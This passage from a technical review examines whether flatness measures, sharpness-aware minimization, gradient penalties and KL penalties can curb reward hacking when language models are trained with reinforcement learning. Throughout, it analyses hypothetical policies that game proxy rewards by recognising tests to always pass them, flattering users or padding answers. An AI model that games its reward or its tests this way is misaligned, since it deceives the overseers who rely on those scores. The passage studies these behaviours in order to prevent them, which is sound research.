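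Rényi sharpness also doesn't measure the overall scale of the curvature at an optimum. An optimum with a curvature of 1 in both directions has the same Rényi sharpness as one with a curvature of 100 in both. So even if Rényi sharpness predicts test performance well, that wouldn't support the argument about reward hacking, which relies on the reward falling slowly around the optimum.

Zhang and colleagues report strong and consistent correlations on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They also tested the 56 vision transformers and 72 CLIP models that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used, and again found a strong correlation where other measures had failed. However, the two groups' tests are only partly comparable.

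One difference is that Zhang and colleagues predict the generalization gap (test loss minus training loss). A network with a training loss of 0.1 and a test loss of 0.9 has a gap of 0.8, while one with losses of 1.0 and 1.2 has a gap of 0.2 but does worse on new data. This may not explain the whole disagreement, because Andriushchenko and colleagues found much the same trends for the gap as for test error. Zhang and colleagues also report no results on shifted data, where the earlier correlations were most clearly negative.

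They also chose $\alpha$ after seeing the results, taking the value with the highest correlation from a list of 37. They tuned the competing measures similarly, choosing the best of 13 radii for SAM and adaptive sharpness. Choosing values this way inflates the correlation, though they found that $\alpha$ values of 0.5 and 1.5 worked well across tasks. Fixing $\alpha$ on one set of models and testing it on another would be more convincing.

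Their theory doesn't fully explain the correlation either. One of their bounds on test loss starts from the log determinant of the Hessian, which is small when the low-loss region has a large volume. In their experiments, the log determinant for the whole network correlated negatively with the generalization gap on all six tasks, from −0.20 to −0.61. Zhang and colleagues accept that invariance is necessary but doesn't guarantee a strong correlation. Ahmed and colleagues also report that their Fisher-based measure tracks generalization better than raw sharpness, but they tested it only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

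### Interventions and single training runs

Defenders of flatness can reply that comparing finished networks is the wrong test, because a regularizer only has to make a network better than it would otherwise have been. SAM often does this. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it beat ordinary training on all seven combinations of network and dataset trained from scratch, by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points. They didn't compensate for SAM's extra computation, but Foret and colleagues had done so and still found a benefit.

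This is a good reason to use SAM, but it doesn't establish that flatness causes the improvement. In the ResNet-18 experiment above, SAM improved accuracy by seven points while making the networks sharper by both invariant measures. SAM may change the learned function in useful ways that these measures don't capture. Wen and colleagues showed in 2023 that some of the flattest models don't generalize, and that SAM can succeed for reasons other than reducing sharpness.

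A measure might also be useful within one training run even if it can't compare different runs. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) proved in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* that a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input is at most the square root of its sharpness times a factor that depends on the sizes of the weights and inputs. That factor stays fairly stable during a single run, so sensitivity tends to fall as sharpness falls. The factor can vary a lot between networks, so the flatter of two networks may be the more sensitive one.

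Chen and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Sharpness and sensitivity fell together late in training. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, the two were related only after the researchers adjusted both for scale, and even then some model families were outliers. In their smaller networks, sharpness correlated more closely with sensitivity than with the generalization gap.

Low sensitivity helps if new inputs differ from the training data by something like noise, but it hurts if they differ in ways that should change the answer. For example, when a language model searches a long document, a typo in the question should not change its answer, but asking for a different fact should.

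The same reasoning supports monitoring flatness during reinforcement learning more than using it to compare policies. Ackermann and colleagues found that sharpness and proxy error fell together within one run, and a similar explanation could apply to that result. This wouldn't imply that the flatter of two separately trained policies is less likely to be hacking its reward.

### From test error to proxy error

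All of these studies measure the flatness of a loss, and none measures the flatness of a return. They also predict a different kind of error. With $\ell$ for the loss on one example, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution the data come from and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the training examples, the two quantities are

$$\text{generalization gap} = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(\theta,z)\big] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,z_i),$$

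$$\text{proxy error} = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\tilde R(s,a) - R^*(s,a)\big].$$

The generalization gap is the difference in one loss between two sets of examples from a fixed distribution, while the proxy error is the difference between two rewards on responses that change as the policy changes. Lambert's distinction between overfitting and over-optimization implies that a policy can have a small generalization gap and a large proxy error. So the claim about reward hacking isn't refuted if flatness fails to predict test error, or supported if SAM improves test accuracy.

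The usual intuition for flat minima also fits proxy error poorly. Chen and colleagues point out that this intuition treats the test loss as the training loss shifted sideways, an assumption with no principled justification. Such a shift raises the loss more in a steep valley than in a gentle one. But if the test loss is the training loss plus a separate error term, the gap at the minimum equals that term, whatever the curvature. A proxy return has this additive form, since it is the true return plus the proxy's average error. Its flatness is informative only if large errors tend to come with steep slopes.

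The results on shifted data are a closer analogy to reward hacking because they test whether a model that does well on its training measure still does well when that measure stops being a reliable guide. HANS is the closest case because a BERT model that relies on shared words can score as well on MNLI as one that uses the sentences' meaning, much as a policy that exploits a proxy reward can earn as much of it as one that does the intended task. Sharpness didn't distinguish the two kinds of BERT model.

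In the CLIP results, models fine-tuned with high learning rates were flatter but had lost more of what they learned in pretraining. A policy could likewise reach a flat region by moving far from its reference policy, to responses for which the reward model has little training data. If so, flatness would be a poor substitute for a KL penalty, which limits that movement directly.

These results are about classifiers, and there is little evidence on the networks used in reinforcement learning. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely examined the correlation between sharpness and generalization for low-rank adapters. Flatness could also be more useful in reinforcement learning, because training follows the gradient of the return and so searches for responses that the proxy scores too highly. The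 classifiers were tested on shifted sets fixed in advance, and their training involved no similar search for images they would get wrong. Penalizing the gradient of the return could slow the search in reinforcement learning even if the flatness of the final policy predicts nothing.

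## Whether regularizers need to be invariant when training uses one parameterization

Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling a network can make it look sharper without changing its behaviour. But a training run starts from one set of weights and follows the gradient in one coordinate system. Supporters of gradient regularization can therefore accept that raw flatness isn't a property of the policy and still base a penalty on it, as long as training doesn't drift among rescaled copies of the same network. Critics argue that the penalty itself causes such drift, and that the same penalty strength has different effects in different networks.

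### How training affects the balance between layers

Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that gradient flow, or gradient descent with infinitely small steps, keeps the differences between layers' squared norms constant. Their theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations.

For two layers, the result follows from the rescaling symmetry. Differentiating $J(\alpha\theta_1, \alpha^{-1}\theta_2) = J(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives $\theta_1 \cdot g_1 = \theta_2 \cdot g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the layers' gradients. Under gradient flow each layer moves along its own gradient, so

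$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\|\theta_1\|^2 - \|\theta_2\|^2\big) = 2\,\theta_1\cdot g_1 - 2\,\theta_2\cdot g_2 = 0.$$

The derivation uses only the symmetry, so it also applies to the query and key matrices in attention.

If the weights start small, this balances the layers. Suppose the two-weight policy from earlier, with mean action $w_1w_2$, starts at $(0.1, 0.02)$, where one weight is five times the other. The difference of squares stays at 0.0096, so when the mean action reaches 1, the weights are about 1.002 and 0.998. But a policy that starts at $(10, 0.1)$ stays unbalanced. Doubling its mean action takes it to roughly $(10, 0.2)$.

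Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a pretrained network, whose weights are no longer small. Gradient flow would preserve whatever imbalance pretraining left. This would keep training from moving among rescaled copies of the network, but it doesn't guarantee that the starting copy is balanced.

Some of the ways real training departs from gradient flow improve the balance. With steps of size $\eta$ and a slope $s$ of the return in the action, each update multiplies the difference of squares in the two-weight policy by $1 - \eta^2s^2$, which shrinks it slightly. Weight decay also shrinks it, by pulling every weight towards zero. The effect of the Adam optimizer is harder to predict because Adam rescales each weight's step separately. If it moves both weights by the same amount at every step, it preserves $w_1 - w_2$ instead of the difference of squares. Du and colleagues'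 theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the reward-hacking experiments, which used Adam.

Kristiadi and colleagues also point out that gradient descent in continuous time follows the same path in any coordinates if its metric changes along with them. This is true of every metric, including ordinary Euclidean distance, so training on the raw weights is a consistent procedure that uses a particular metric.

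### Lowering the penalty without changing the policy

A gradient penalty breaks the conservation law because, unlike the return, it differs between rescaled copies. For the two-weight policy, the penalty is $\gamma s^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. Adding it to gradient flow gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(w_1^2 - w_2^2\big) = -4\gamma s^2\big(w_1^2 - w_2^2\big),$$

so the weights move towards balance for as long as the return has a slope. Going from $(10, 0.1)$ to $(1, 1)$ cuts the penalty by 98% and leaves every action the same. A falling gradient norm during training could therefore partly reflect rebalancing, and a reduction of this kind does nothing to prevent reward hacking.

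Once the layers are balanced, the penalty can fall further only if the policy changes. For a given slope, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to $2|w_1w_2|$, the squared Jacobian norm of the flattest copy. This minimum is invariant because it is taken over all copies of the policy. If training fully optimized the regularized objective, it would end at the flattest copy of some policy, and the initial balance wouldn't matter.

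An engineer could get the same invariance directly by replacing $\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2$ with its minimum over rescalings, $2\|g_1\|\|g_2\|$. In the two-weight policy, however, this penalty favors smaller mean actions. A policy with a mean action of 5 gets ten times the penalty of one with a mean action of 0.5 and the same slope. The method also fails for weights that feed into a normalization layer, because rescaling them can keep lowering the penalty without changing the policy or ever reaching a minimum.

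Rebalancing was probably small in the experiments on language models. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Ackermann and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-weight policies on AlpacaFarm for up to 1,000 steps, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for gradient regularization, so a weight could move by roughly 0.005 in total if every step pointed in the same direction. If a typical weight is about 0.03, a layer could grow or shrink by at most about a sixth. This could change that layer's contribution to the penalty by around a third, which is far too little to produce the fiftyfold difference between $(10, 0.1)$ and $(1, 1)$.

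The regularized and unregularized policies started from the same weights and stayed close to the same balance, so rescaling is unlikely to explain why only one hacked its reward. But training also never gets near the point where the starting balance stops mattering, so the balance left by pretraining determines how much each layer contributes to the penalty throughout the run.

### Whether a penalty's strength carries over

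If the balance differs between networks, a value of $\gamma$ that works in one may be too weak or too strong in another. Kristiadi and colleagues similarly warn that a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the optimizer's steps, may work well in one parameterization but not in another.

Ackermann and colleagues had to tune $\gamma$ in their experiments with human-style preferences. They tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for the two smaller Qwen models and used 0.003 for the largest. In the mathematics experiments, an untuned value of 0.001 worked well for both model sizes. They also had to tune the strength of the KL penalty, which doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled, so having to tune $\gamma$ isn't by itself evidence of a parameterization problem.

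Kim and Sim's results suggest that SAM can be fairly insensitive to its weight-space radius. They settled on a radius of 0.01 for image generators with quite different architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. With Stable Diffusion 3 and DRTune, radii of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave training rewards of 31.65, 32.01 and 31.56. If a hundredfold change in the radius makes so little difference, moderate differences in layer balance may not matter much either. However, they didn't rescale any network, and changing one layer's scale is different from changing the overall radius.

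The scale of the reward also affects a gradient penalty. Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the return and its gradient by $c$, so the objective becomes

$$cJ - \gamma\|c\nabla J\|^2 = c\big(J - c\gamma\|\nabla J\|^2\big).$$

The squared gradient grows with the square of the reward scale, so making the rewards ten times larger makes the gradient penalty ten times stronger relative to the reward, while a KL penalty becomes ten times weaker. Standard GRPO avoids this by dividing rewards by their spread within each group of responses, but Ackermann and colleagues used a variant without that normalization. Using a metric that makes the penalty invariant to how the weights are parameterized doesn't remove the dependence on reward scale. Reusing a value of $\gamma$ on another task therefore requires matching the reward scales as well as the networks.

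### Choosing which weights to perturb

A designer can also choose which weights the penalty covers. Ackermann and colleagues' usual method shifts only the transformer blocks, which amounts to penalizing only the blocks' part of the gradient. They compared this with shifting every weight, including the input embeddings and output layer, using Pythia 1B on the summarization task. These are the win rates, with one random seed per setting:

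| Strength $\gamma$ | Transformer blocks only | All weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 48.7% | 48.9% | −0.2 |
| 0.001 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 9.3 |
| 0.003 | 55.5% | 53.6% | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 47.6% | 47.0% | 0.6 |

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that shifting the embeddings may destabilize training because the embeddings have an unusually large effect on the model. If so, raw distance is a poor measure of how much a shift changes the policy, as the critics argue.

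But nearly all of the evidence comes from one run. The same run appears in the comparison of reused and fresh responses, where fresh ones gave 49.3% at $\gamma = 0.001$. Correcting the reused responses for the shift in the policy gave 49.4%, even though the correction factors were mostly close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Three different changes to the run each lowered its score to about 49%, so the original run may have been lucky, though the 55.5% at the next strength suggests that it wasn't only luck. At the best strength for each method, shifting only the blocks scores 4.8 points higher, but one seed isn't enough to tell whether that would recur.

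Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that regularizers need to be invariant. Excluding the embeddings changes which directions the penalty covers but doesn't rescale anything, and the blocks still have the symmetries of attention and normalization.

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) perturbed only the output layer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO sometimes lowers the probability of the preferred responses too, which Luo and colleagues call the squeezing effect.

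Their explanation starts from a simplified model in which only the output layer learns. This layer computes logits, the raw scores that the model turns into word probabilities. Let $e_k$ be the error in those probabilities along a direction with curvature $\lambda_k$. One SAM update changes it to approximately

$$\big(1 - \kappa\,[\lambda_k + \tilde\rho\,\lambda_k^2]\big)\,e_k,$$

where $\kappa$ is the learning rate times the squared length of the layer's input, and $\tilde\rho$ is the rescaled SAM radius. Ordinary training has $\tilde\rho = 0$. Pushing down a rejected response acts like a negative learning rate, so the errors grow, and they grow fastest where the curvature is high. Giving $\tilde\rho$ the same sign as the learning rate slows this growth. With $\kappa = -0.1$ and $\tilde\rho = -1$, the growth per step falls from 5% to 2.5% in a direction with curvature 0.5, but only from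 0.5% to 0.48% where the curvature is 0.05.

The method improved DPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Pythia 2.8B's win rate against the human-preferred responses rose from 56.4% to 60.5%, and on TL;DR it rose from 34.8% to 36.6%. Luo and colleagues also trained Gemma 2B to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary DPO lowered its refusal rate on test prompts from 72.3% to 70.8%, while DPO with the perturbation raised it to 75.4%. The perturbation added only 2–3% to training time because it needs no second pass through the rest of the network.

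Despite its name, this version of SAM measures distance in the output layer's weights, not in the logits. Multiplying the gain and bias of the last normalization layer by $\alpha$ and dividing the output weights by $\alpha$ leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but a weight shift of the same length then moves the logits $\alpha$ times as far. The useful radius also depends heavily on which weights the method perturbs. The best results came at a radius of 0.0001, while 0.01, which is within the usual range for ordinary SAM, gave a lower win rate on TL;DR than no perturbation.

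Luo and colleagues' gains probably come from steadier training. They aren't evidence about reward hacking, because DPO has no reward model with sharp peaks to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues give the lack of a reward model as a possible reason why resetting the reference policy did little for DPO in their tests. Luo and colleagues' gains also don't contradict the ablation by Ackermann and colleagues, who never perturbed the output layer without the input embeddings.

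### Measuring distance in the policy's outputs

In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) address the problem of raw distance. Their method, sharpness-aware policy optimization, is for robots that have to learn a task without causing much damage along the way. They point out that a small shift in the weights doesn't guarantee a similar policy. In the two-weight policy with noise of 0.5, for example, shifts of length 0.1 from $(1, 1)$ change the policy by a KL divergence of up to about 0.04, but shifts of the same length from $(10, 0.1)$ change it by up to about 2.

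They therefore adapt Fisher SAM. Their neighbourhood contains all policies whose KL divergence from the current one, averaged over the states it visits, is at most $\delta$, which is approximately all weight shifts $\epsilon$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^\top F\epsilon \le \delta$. If $g$ is the gradient of the return, the worst shift in this region is

$$\epsilon = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

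The rest of the update works as in SAM.

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing algorithms for safe reinforcement learning and tested them on two navigation tasks and two walking robots, with five random seeds each. It improved safety, performance or both on every task. It also consistently outperformed the same method with SAM's ordinary ball of weights. This is the most direct evidence here that a policy-based distance can be better than raw distance, but it comes from robot tasks and doesn't involve a faulty reward. The comparison also doesn't isolate invariance, since the two neighbourhoods differ in shape even in a well-balanced network. With SHAPO, training on one navigation task took 100 minutes instead of 85. The extra computation could be a bigger obstacle for language models, because even a good approximation to their Fisher matrix is hard to compute.

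Their analysis of a simple Gaussian policy suggests how such methods could slow reward hacking. Suppose the policy takes an action three standard deviations from its mean, and the perturbation moves the mean by 0.1 standard deviations. If the action turns out well, SHAPO's update towards it is about 24% smaller than the ordinary one, and if it turns out badly, the update away from it is about 30% larger. A newly discovered hack is also a rare action with a high score, so the policy would adopt it more slowly, as it would a rare legitimate improvement. The effect doesn't depend on invariance, because in this example the KL neighbourhood and the ordinary ball are the same.

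The KL penalty used against reward hacking also measures distance between policies, but from a fixed reference policy instead of the current one. It is invariant under reparameterization because it depends only on the two policies' outputs. It also adds information that is not in the weights or the proxy reward, because the designers chose the reference policy and have some reason to trust it. A model that almost never wrote surplus HTML tags before reinforcement learning is penalized for starting to write them, however flat the reward is around that behaviour.

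This information is useful only if the penalty is strong enough. Suppose a hack scores one point more than an honest answer but is a million times less likely under the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy under the penalty is still about 6,700 times more likely to give the honest answer than the hack. With $\beta = 0.05$, which Ackermann and colleagues used in their mathematics experiments, the hack is about 490 times more likely than the honest answer.

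An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for acting randomly, is invariant too. If there are $N$ possible responses, the entropy of the policy is

$$\log N - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big),$$

so the bonus is a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses uniformly among all responses. For text, nearly all of those responses are nonsense. The bonus can stop a policy from concentrating on a single hack, but it doesn't favour honest responses over hacks.

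*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) found that an entropy bonus made policies more robust to noise in their observations of chaotic systems. It related this to flatness using the trace of the Fisher matrix for the network that computes the mean action. But doubling the standard deviation of a Gaussian policy divides this trace by four even if the network stays the same, so a bonus that rewards noise can lower the trace directly. The trace also depends on how the weights are scaled, although the bonus doesn't.

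The table compares these regularizers with the others in the debate. The last column shows how each one's strength relative to the reward changes when every reward is multiplied by ten.

| Regularizer | What it treats as a nearby policy | Does it survive rescaling? | Rewards ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Output probabilities close to a trusted reference | Yes | Ten times weaker |
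| Entropy bonus | Output probabilities close to uniform | Yes | Ten times weaker |
| Gradient penalty | Weights a short raw distance away | No | Ten times stronger |
| SAM | Weights within a fixed radius | No | No change |
| Adaptive SAM | Each weight within a percentage of its size | Yes, apart from the stability constant | No change |
| Natural-gradient norm, $g^\top F^{-1}g$ | Output probabilities close to the current policy's | Yes, with an exact Fisher matrix | Ten times stronger |
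| SAM with a KL neighbourhood | Policies within a fixed KL divergence of the current one | Yes, with an exact Fisher matrix | No change |
| Evolution strategies | Weights with random noise of a fixed size | No | No change |
| Output-space perturbation | Outputs within a chosen distance | Yes | No change |

Invariance doesn't predict which of these regularizers works best. The gradient penalty isn't invariant, yet it beat the invariant KL penalty in most of Ackermann and colleagues' comparisons. The natural-gradient norm is invariant, but for a policy that can take any set of probabilities it equals the variance of the reward, which need not reflect whether the reward is right. Perturbing the output is easy for images but harder for text, where a designer would have to either choose a distance between responses or perturb the logits. A regularizer's definition of a nearby policy has to match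 the proxy's errors, and invariance alone doesn't ensure this.

### A test with rescaled attention

An experiment could settle how much the parameterization matters in practice by training two copies of a pretrained policy with each regularizer and comparing how much they hack. One copy would be unchanged. In the other, every attention layer would have its query matrix and any query bias multiplied by 8, and its key matrix and any key bias divided by 8, which leaves the model's outputs the same. Scaling by a power of two avoids rounding errors in ordinary floating-point arithmetic because it changes only the exponents. The school mathematics task with a weak judge would suit this experiment well, because the unregularized policy reliably hacks the judge and an answer check measures the true reward.

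Rescaling divides the queries' squared gradient by 64 and multiplies the keys' by 64. If each made up 1% of the total squared gradient before rescaling, the keys now make up about 40%, and the total is about 1.6 times as large. A gradient penalty of the same strength would therefore restrict the keys far more than before, while a KL penalty would be unaffected.

A simple comparison would mix the regularizer's effect with the optimizer's. Adam takes steps of about the same size whatever the gradient's scale, so it would change the smaller key weights by a larger fraction and the larger query weights by a smaller one. Even an unregularized policy would learn differently. Multiplying the learning rate by 8 for the queries and dividing it by 8 for the keys cancels this effect, apart from Adam's small stability constant. Weight decay would also have to be off, and gradient clipping, which shortens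 gradients above a fixed length, would have to be off or measure length in the original scale.

With these corrections, the original and rescaled models should learn the same policies when training uses no regularizer, a KL penalty or exact adaptive SAM. Confirming this would also test whether the experiment works as intended. Any remaining difference under a gradient penalty or ordinary SAM would arise because those methods depend on how the weights are scaled.

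If the gradient penalty prevents hacking equally well in both models, the reparameterization objection matters little in practice, at least for imbalances of this size. If the penalty works in the rescaled model only with a different $\gamma$, retuning $\gamma$ is enough. If no value of $\gamma$ works there, the penalty's success depends on the relative scale of the layers, and designers would need an invariant version or a way to balance the network first.

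The test is feasible and would take about 50 hours on eight GPUs. Three scales, four regularizers and three random seeds would make 36 runs, assuming 84 minutes per run, as in Ackermann and colleagues' eight-GPU experiments with a half-billion-weight policy.

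## Whether a reward hack can itself be flat

Even a fully invariant gradient penalty wouldn't help against a hack at a flat maximum of the proxy reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization could even cause reward hacking in that case, and that the gradient norm could mislead anyone monitoring it during training. They saw no such case in their experiments and knew of no proxy reward with this property. But flat hacks are easy to construct, even for a policy that only chooses between two responses.

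### A policy with two responses

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with either a hack or a good answer, and the proxy gives the hack 1.0 and the good answer 0.8. The policy has one weight $\theta$, the difference between the two logits, so the probability of the hack is $p = \sigma(\theta)$. The return and its slope are

$$J(\theta) = 0.8 + 0.2\,p, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 0.2\,p(1-p).$$

| | Mostly good answers | Evenly split | Mostly hacks |
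|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $\theta$ | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Probability of the hack | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| Proxy return | 0.801 | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| Slope of the return | 0.0013 | 0.05 | 0.0013 |

The slope is the same at both ends because $p(1-p)$ doesn't change when $p$ is replaced by $1-p$. Only the hack is a maximum of the proxy, while the good answer sits on a plateau that gradient ascent leaves slowly. But a designer can't tell from the slope alone which of the two responses the policy has settled on.

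Testing a larger shift in the weight doesn't help either. Moving $\theta$ by 1 in the worse direction lowers the proxy reward by 0.0023 at the hack and by 0.0008 at the good answer, where that reward is already near its minimum. If the proxy had scored the good answer 1.0 and the hack 0.8, these two numbers would swap, because the difference depends on which response the proxy scores higher, not on which is correct.

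A gradient penalty does affect how the policy gets to the hack. With the objective $J - \gamma\,(dJ/d\theta)^2$, the update is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}\left(1 - 2\gamma\,\frac{d^2J}{d\theta^2}\right), \qquad \frac{d^2J}{d\theta^2} = 0.2\,p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

The second derivative is positive while the hack is the less likely response, and peaks at about 0.019 when $p$ is 0.21. If $\gamma$ is below about 26, the penalty slows the policy's approach to the hack but doesn't stop it. If $\gamma$ is 50, a policy that starts with a 0.7% chance of hacking stops at about 6%. But a policy that starts at 50% still ends up at the hack, and gets there faster than it would without the penalty.

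So the penalty works here as a barrier against rare responses. This could explain some of its success in language models, since a pretrained model almost never adds invented HTML tags to its answers. The barrier would equally block a rare good answer that scored higher than a common bad one. It is also weaker when the score difference is smaller. To stop a hack that scores only 0.05 more than the good answer, $\gamma$ would have to exceed about 104. (These values aren't comparable to the strengths used for language models, whose gradients have a different scale.)

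A KL penalty can distinguish the two ends because it measures distance from a reference policy that the designers chose. If the reference gives the hack a probability of 0.007 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the penalty hacks about 5% of the time.

### The natural gradient and the variance of the reward

Changing the metric doesn't remove the problem. Take a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate logit $\theta_a$ for every response $a$ to a single prompt. Its gradient and Fisher matrix are

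$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi_a\big(\tilde R_a - J\big), \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top.$$

The squared natural-gradient norm, $\nabla J^\top F^{-1} \nabla J$, requires a vector $v$ that satisfies $Fv = \nabla J$. The choice $v_a = \tilde R_a - J$ works, because its average under the policy is zero and the second term of $F$ then drops out. (The Fisher matrix has no ordinary inverse here, since adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, but the gradient has no component in that direction.) Multiplying by the gradient gives

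$$\nabla J^\top v = \sum_a \pi_a\big(\tilde R_a - J\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\tilde R_a\big].$$

The invariant squared gradient is therefore the variance of the proxy reward under the policy. In the two-response example it equals $0.04\,p(1-p)$, which is 0.01 when the policy is evenly split and about 0.0003 at both ends. A neural network usually can't adjust every probability separately, so the variance is only an upper limit on its squared gradient. With many prompts, the limit is the variance within each prompt, averaged over prompts. In every case, the invariant gradient vanishes when all the policy's likely responses to each prompt get the same score, whether or not they deserve it.

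By this measure, an exploit can be flatter than an honest solution. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. An honest policy that passes 90% of the time has a reward variance of 0.09, while one that recognizes the tests and always passes has a variance of zero. If both policies are tabular, a penalty on the natural gradient would favour the exploit, which also earns more reward on average.

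The ordinary gradient has a similar limit. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that, for rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient for a single prompt satisfies

$$\|\nabla J_s(\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,C\;\mathrm{SD}\big[\tilde R\big]^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the response in tokens (words or parts of words), $C$ is the largest norm of the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights, and SD is the standard deviation of the reward under the policy. Rescaling the weights can change $C$, but if the reward doesn't vary at all, the gradient is zero under every parameterization. For long responses the bound is loose, so the gradient becomes small with certainty only when the standard deviation is very low.

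Earlier researchers knew that the gradient of a softmax policy vanishes when the policy is almost deterministic. Razin and colleagues treat that as a special case and consider it unlikely for language models, which seldom put nearly all their probability on one response. The general condition, that the policy's likely responses all receive nearly the same reward, is easier to meet. For example, if a policy flattered its users in many different wordings and the reward model gave every version the same score, the gradient would be zero even though the policy was far from deterministic.

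Flat regions with poor responses occur in practice. Razin and colleagues examined two pretrained language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the reward hardly varied and averaged well below the best achievable. Reinforcement learning had little effect on the rewards for those prompts. These plateaus were present at the start of training, so they were not hacks that training had found. In later work from 2025, Razin and colleagues noted that the same reward model can produce high reward variance for one policy and low variance for another. Flatness therefore depends on both the policy and the proxy, and a designer can't establish it by inspecting the reward model alone.

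A flat hack may also be hard to undo. Suppose the designers notice the hack in the two-response example and cut its reward from 1.0 to 0. If the policy already hacks 99.3% of the time, the slope of the corrected return has a magnitude of only 0.0053, compared with 0.2 for an evenly split policy. In GRPO with eight responses per group, about 95% of the groups would contain only hacks, and those groups would contribute nothing to the update because all their responses get the same score.

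Razin and colleagues describe reversing a model's existing behaviour as a typical case in which gradients vanish. The most promising remedy they found was a short phase of supervised training on good responses before reinforcement learning. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with examples for every prompt. So correcting the proxy may not be enough to remove an established hack, and designers may also have to show the model better answers.

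Monitoring the gradient norm has a related weakness. Prompts on which the policy has fully adopted a hack contribute almost nothing to the batch gradient, so the norm mainly reflects prompts on which scores still vary.

### Confidence and the scale of the outputs

A policy can also become flatter just by becoming more confident. Raising the logit difference in the two-response example from 5 to 10 leaves the hack as the most likely response but cuts the slope from 0.0013 to about 0.000009. This changes the probabilities, so it isn't a function-preserving rescaling, and a measure that is invariant under reparameterization needn't correct for it.

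Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the same effect in classifiers. Once a network labels every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs moves both the loss and the adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any predicted label. They show this happens even in a linear model. Logit normalization (dividing the outputs by their standard deviation) removes the effect and makes networks with different training losses easier to compare.

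However, logit normalization doesn't distinguish a hack from a good answer. With two responses, it sets the logit difference to 2 for every positive $\theta$ and to −2 for every negative one. The normalized policy hacks 88% of the time in one case and 12% in the other, but small shifts in $\theta$ don't change its return in either case, so both policies look perfectly flat. Normalization is also less suitable for a policy than for a classifier. Rescaling a classifier's logits doesn't change the label it chooses. But a policy samples its responses, so rescaling its logits changes the response probabilities, and we end up measuring the flatness of a different policy.

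### Cruder policies in a gridworld

The local learning coefficient (LLC), which is lower at more degenerate optima, doesn't depend on the reward's variance in this way. Elliott and colleagues tracked it in an agent that moves around an 11 × 11 grid looking for cheese and gets more reward the sooner it reaches it. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. The policy was a convolutional network trained with a basic policy-gradient method. In these runs, training typically moved through three plateaus, with abrupt changes between them. The table gives averages over 25 training runs.

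| Stage | What the agent does | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on a shortest path | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell from stage to stage while the coefficient rose, so the crudest policy was the flattest by this measure. A designer who chose among several trained agents by picking the lowest coefficient would get one that ignores the cheese.

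The mean coefficients of the last two stages differ by about 203, which is enough for the idealized Bayesian learner in the paper's theory to prefer the cruder policy for a long time. For example, if the corner policy's regret were 0.05 higher than the cheese policy's, the learner would prefer the corner policy until about 43,000 episodes.

Elliott and colleagues point out that if the designer wanted the agent to find the cheese, stopping training early would leave it with the wrong goal. They also cite earlier work in which agents trained with the cheese always in the corner learned to go to the corner, and still went there when the cheese was somewhere else. This is closer to reward hacking, because going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward during training.

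The main experiment doesn't include a reward hack, though. Its crude policies earned less training reward than the final policy, whereas a hack earns more than honest behaviour. The experiment shows that a flatter policy can be worse, but not that hacks are usually flatter. Whether a hack is flatter probably depends on how complicated it is. Padding an answer is simple, while finding a bug in a testing system may take a more complicated policy than solving the task.

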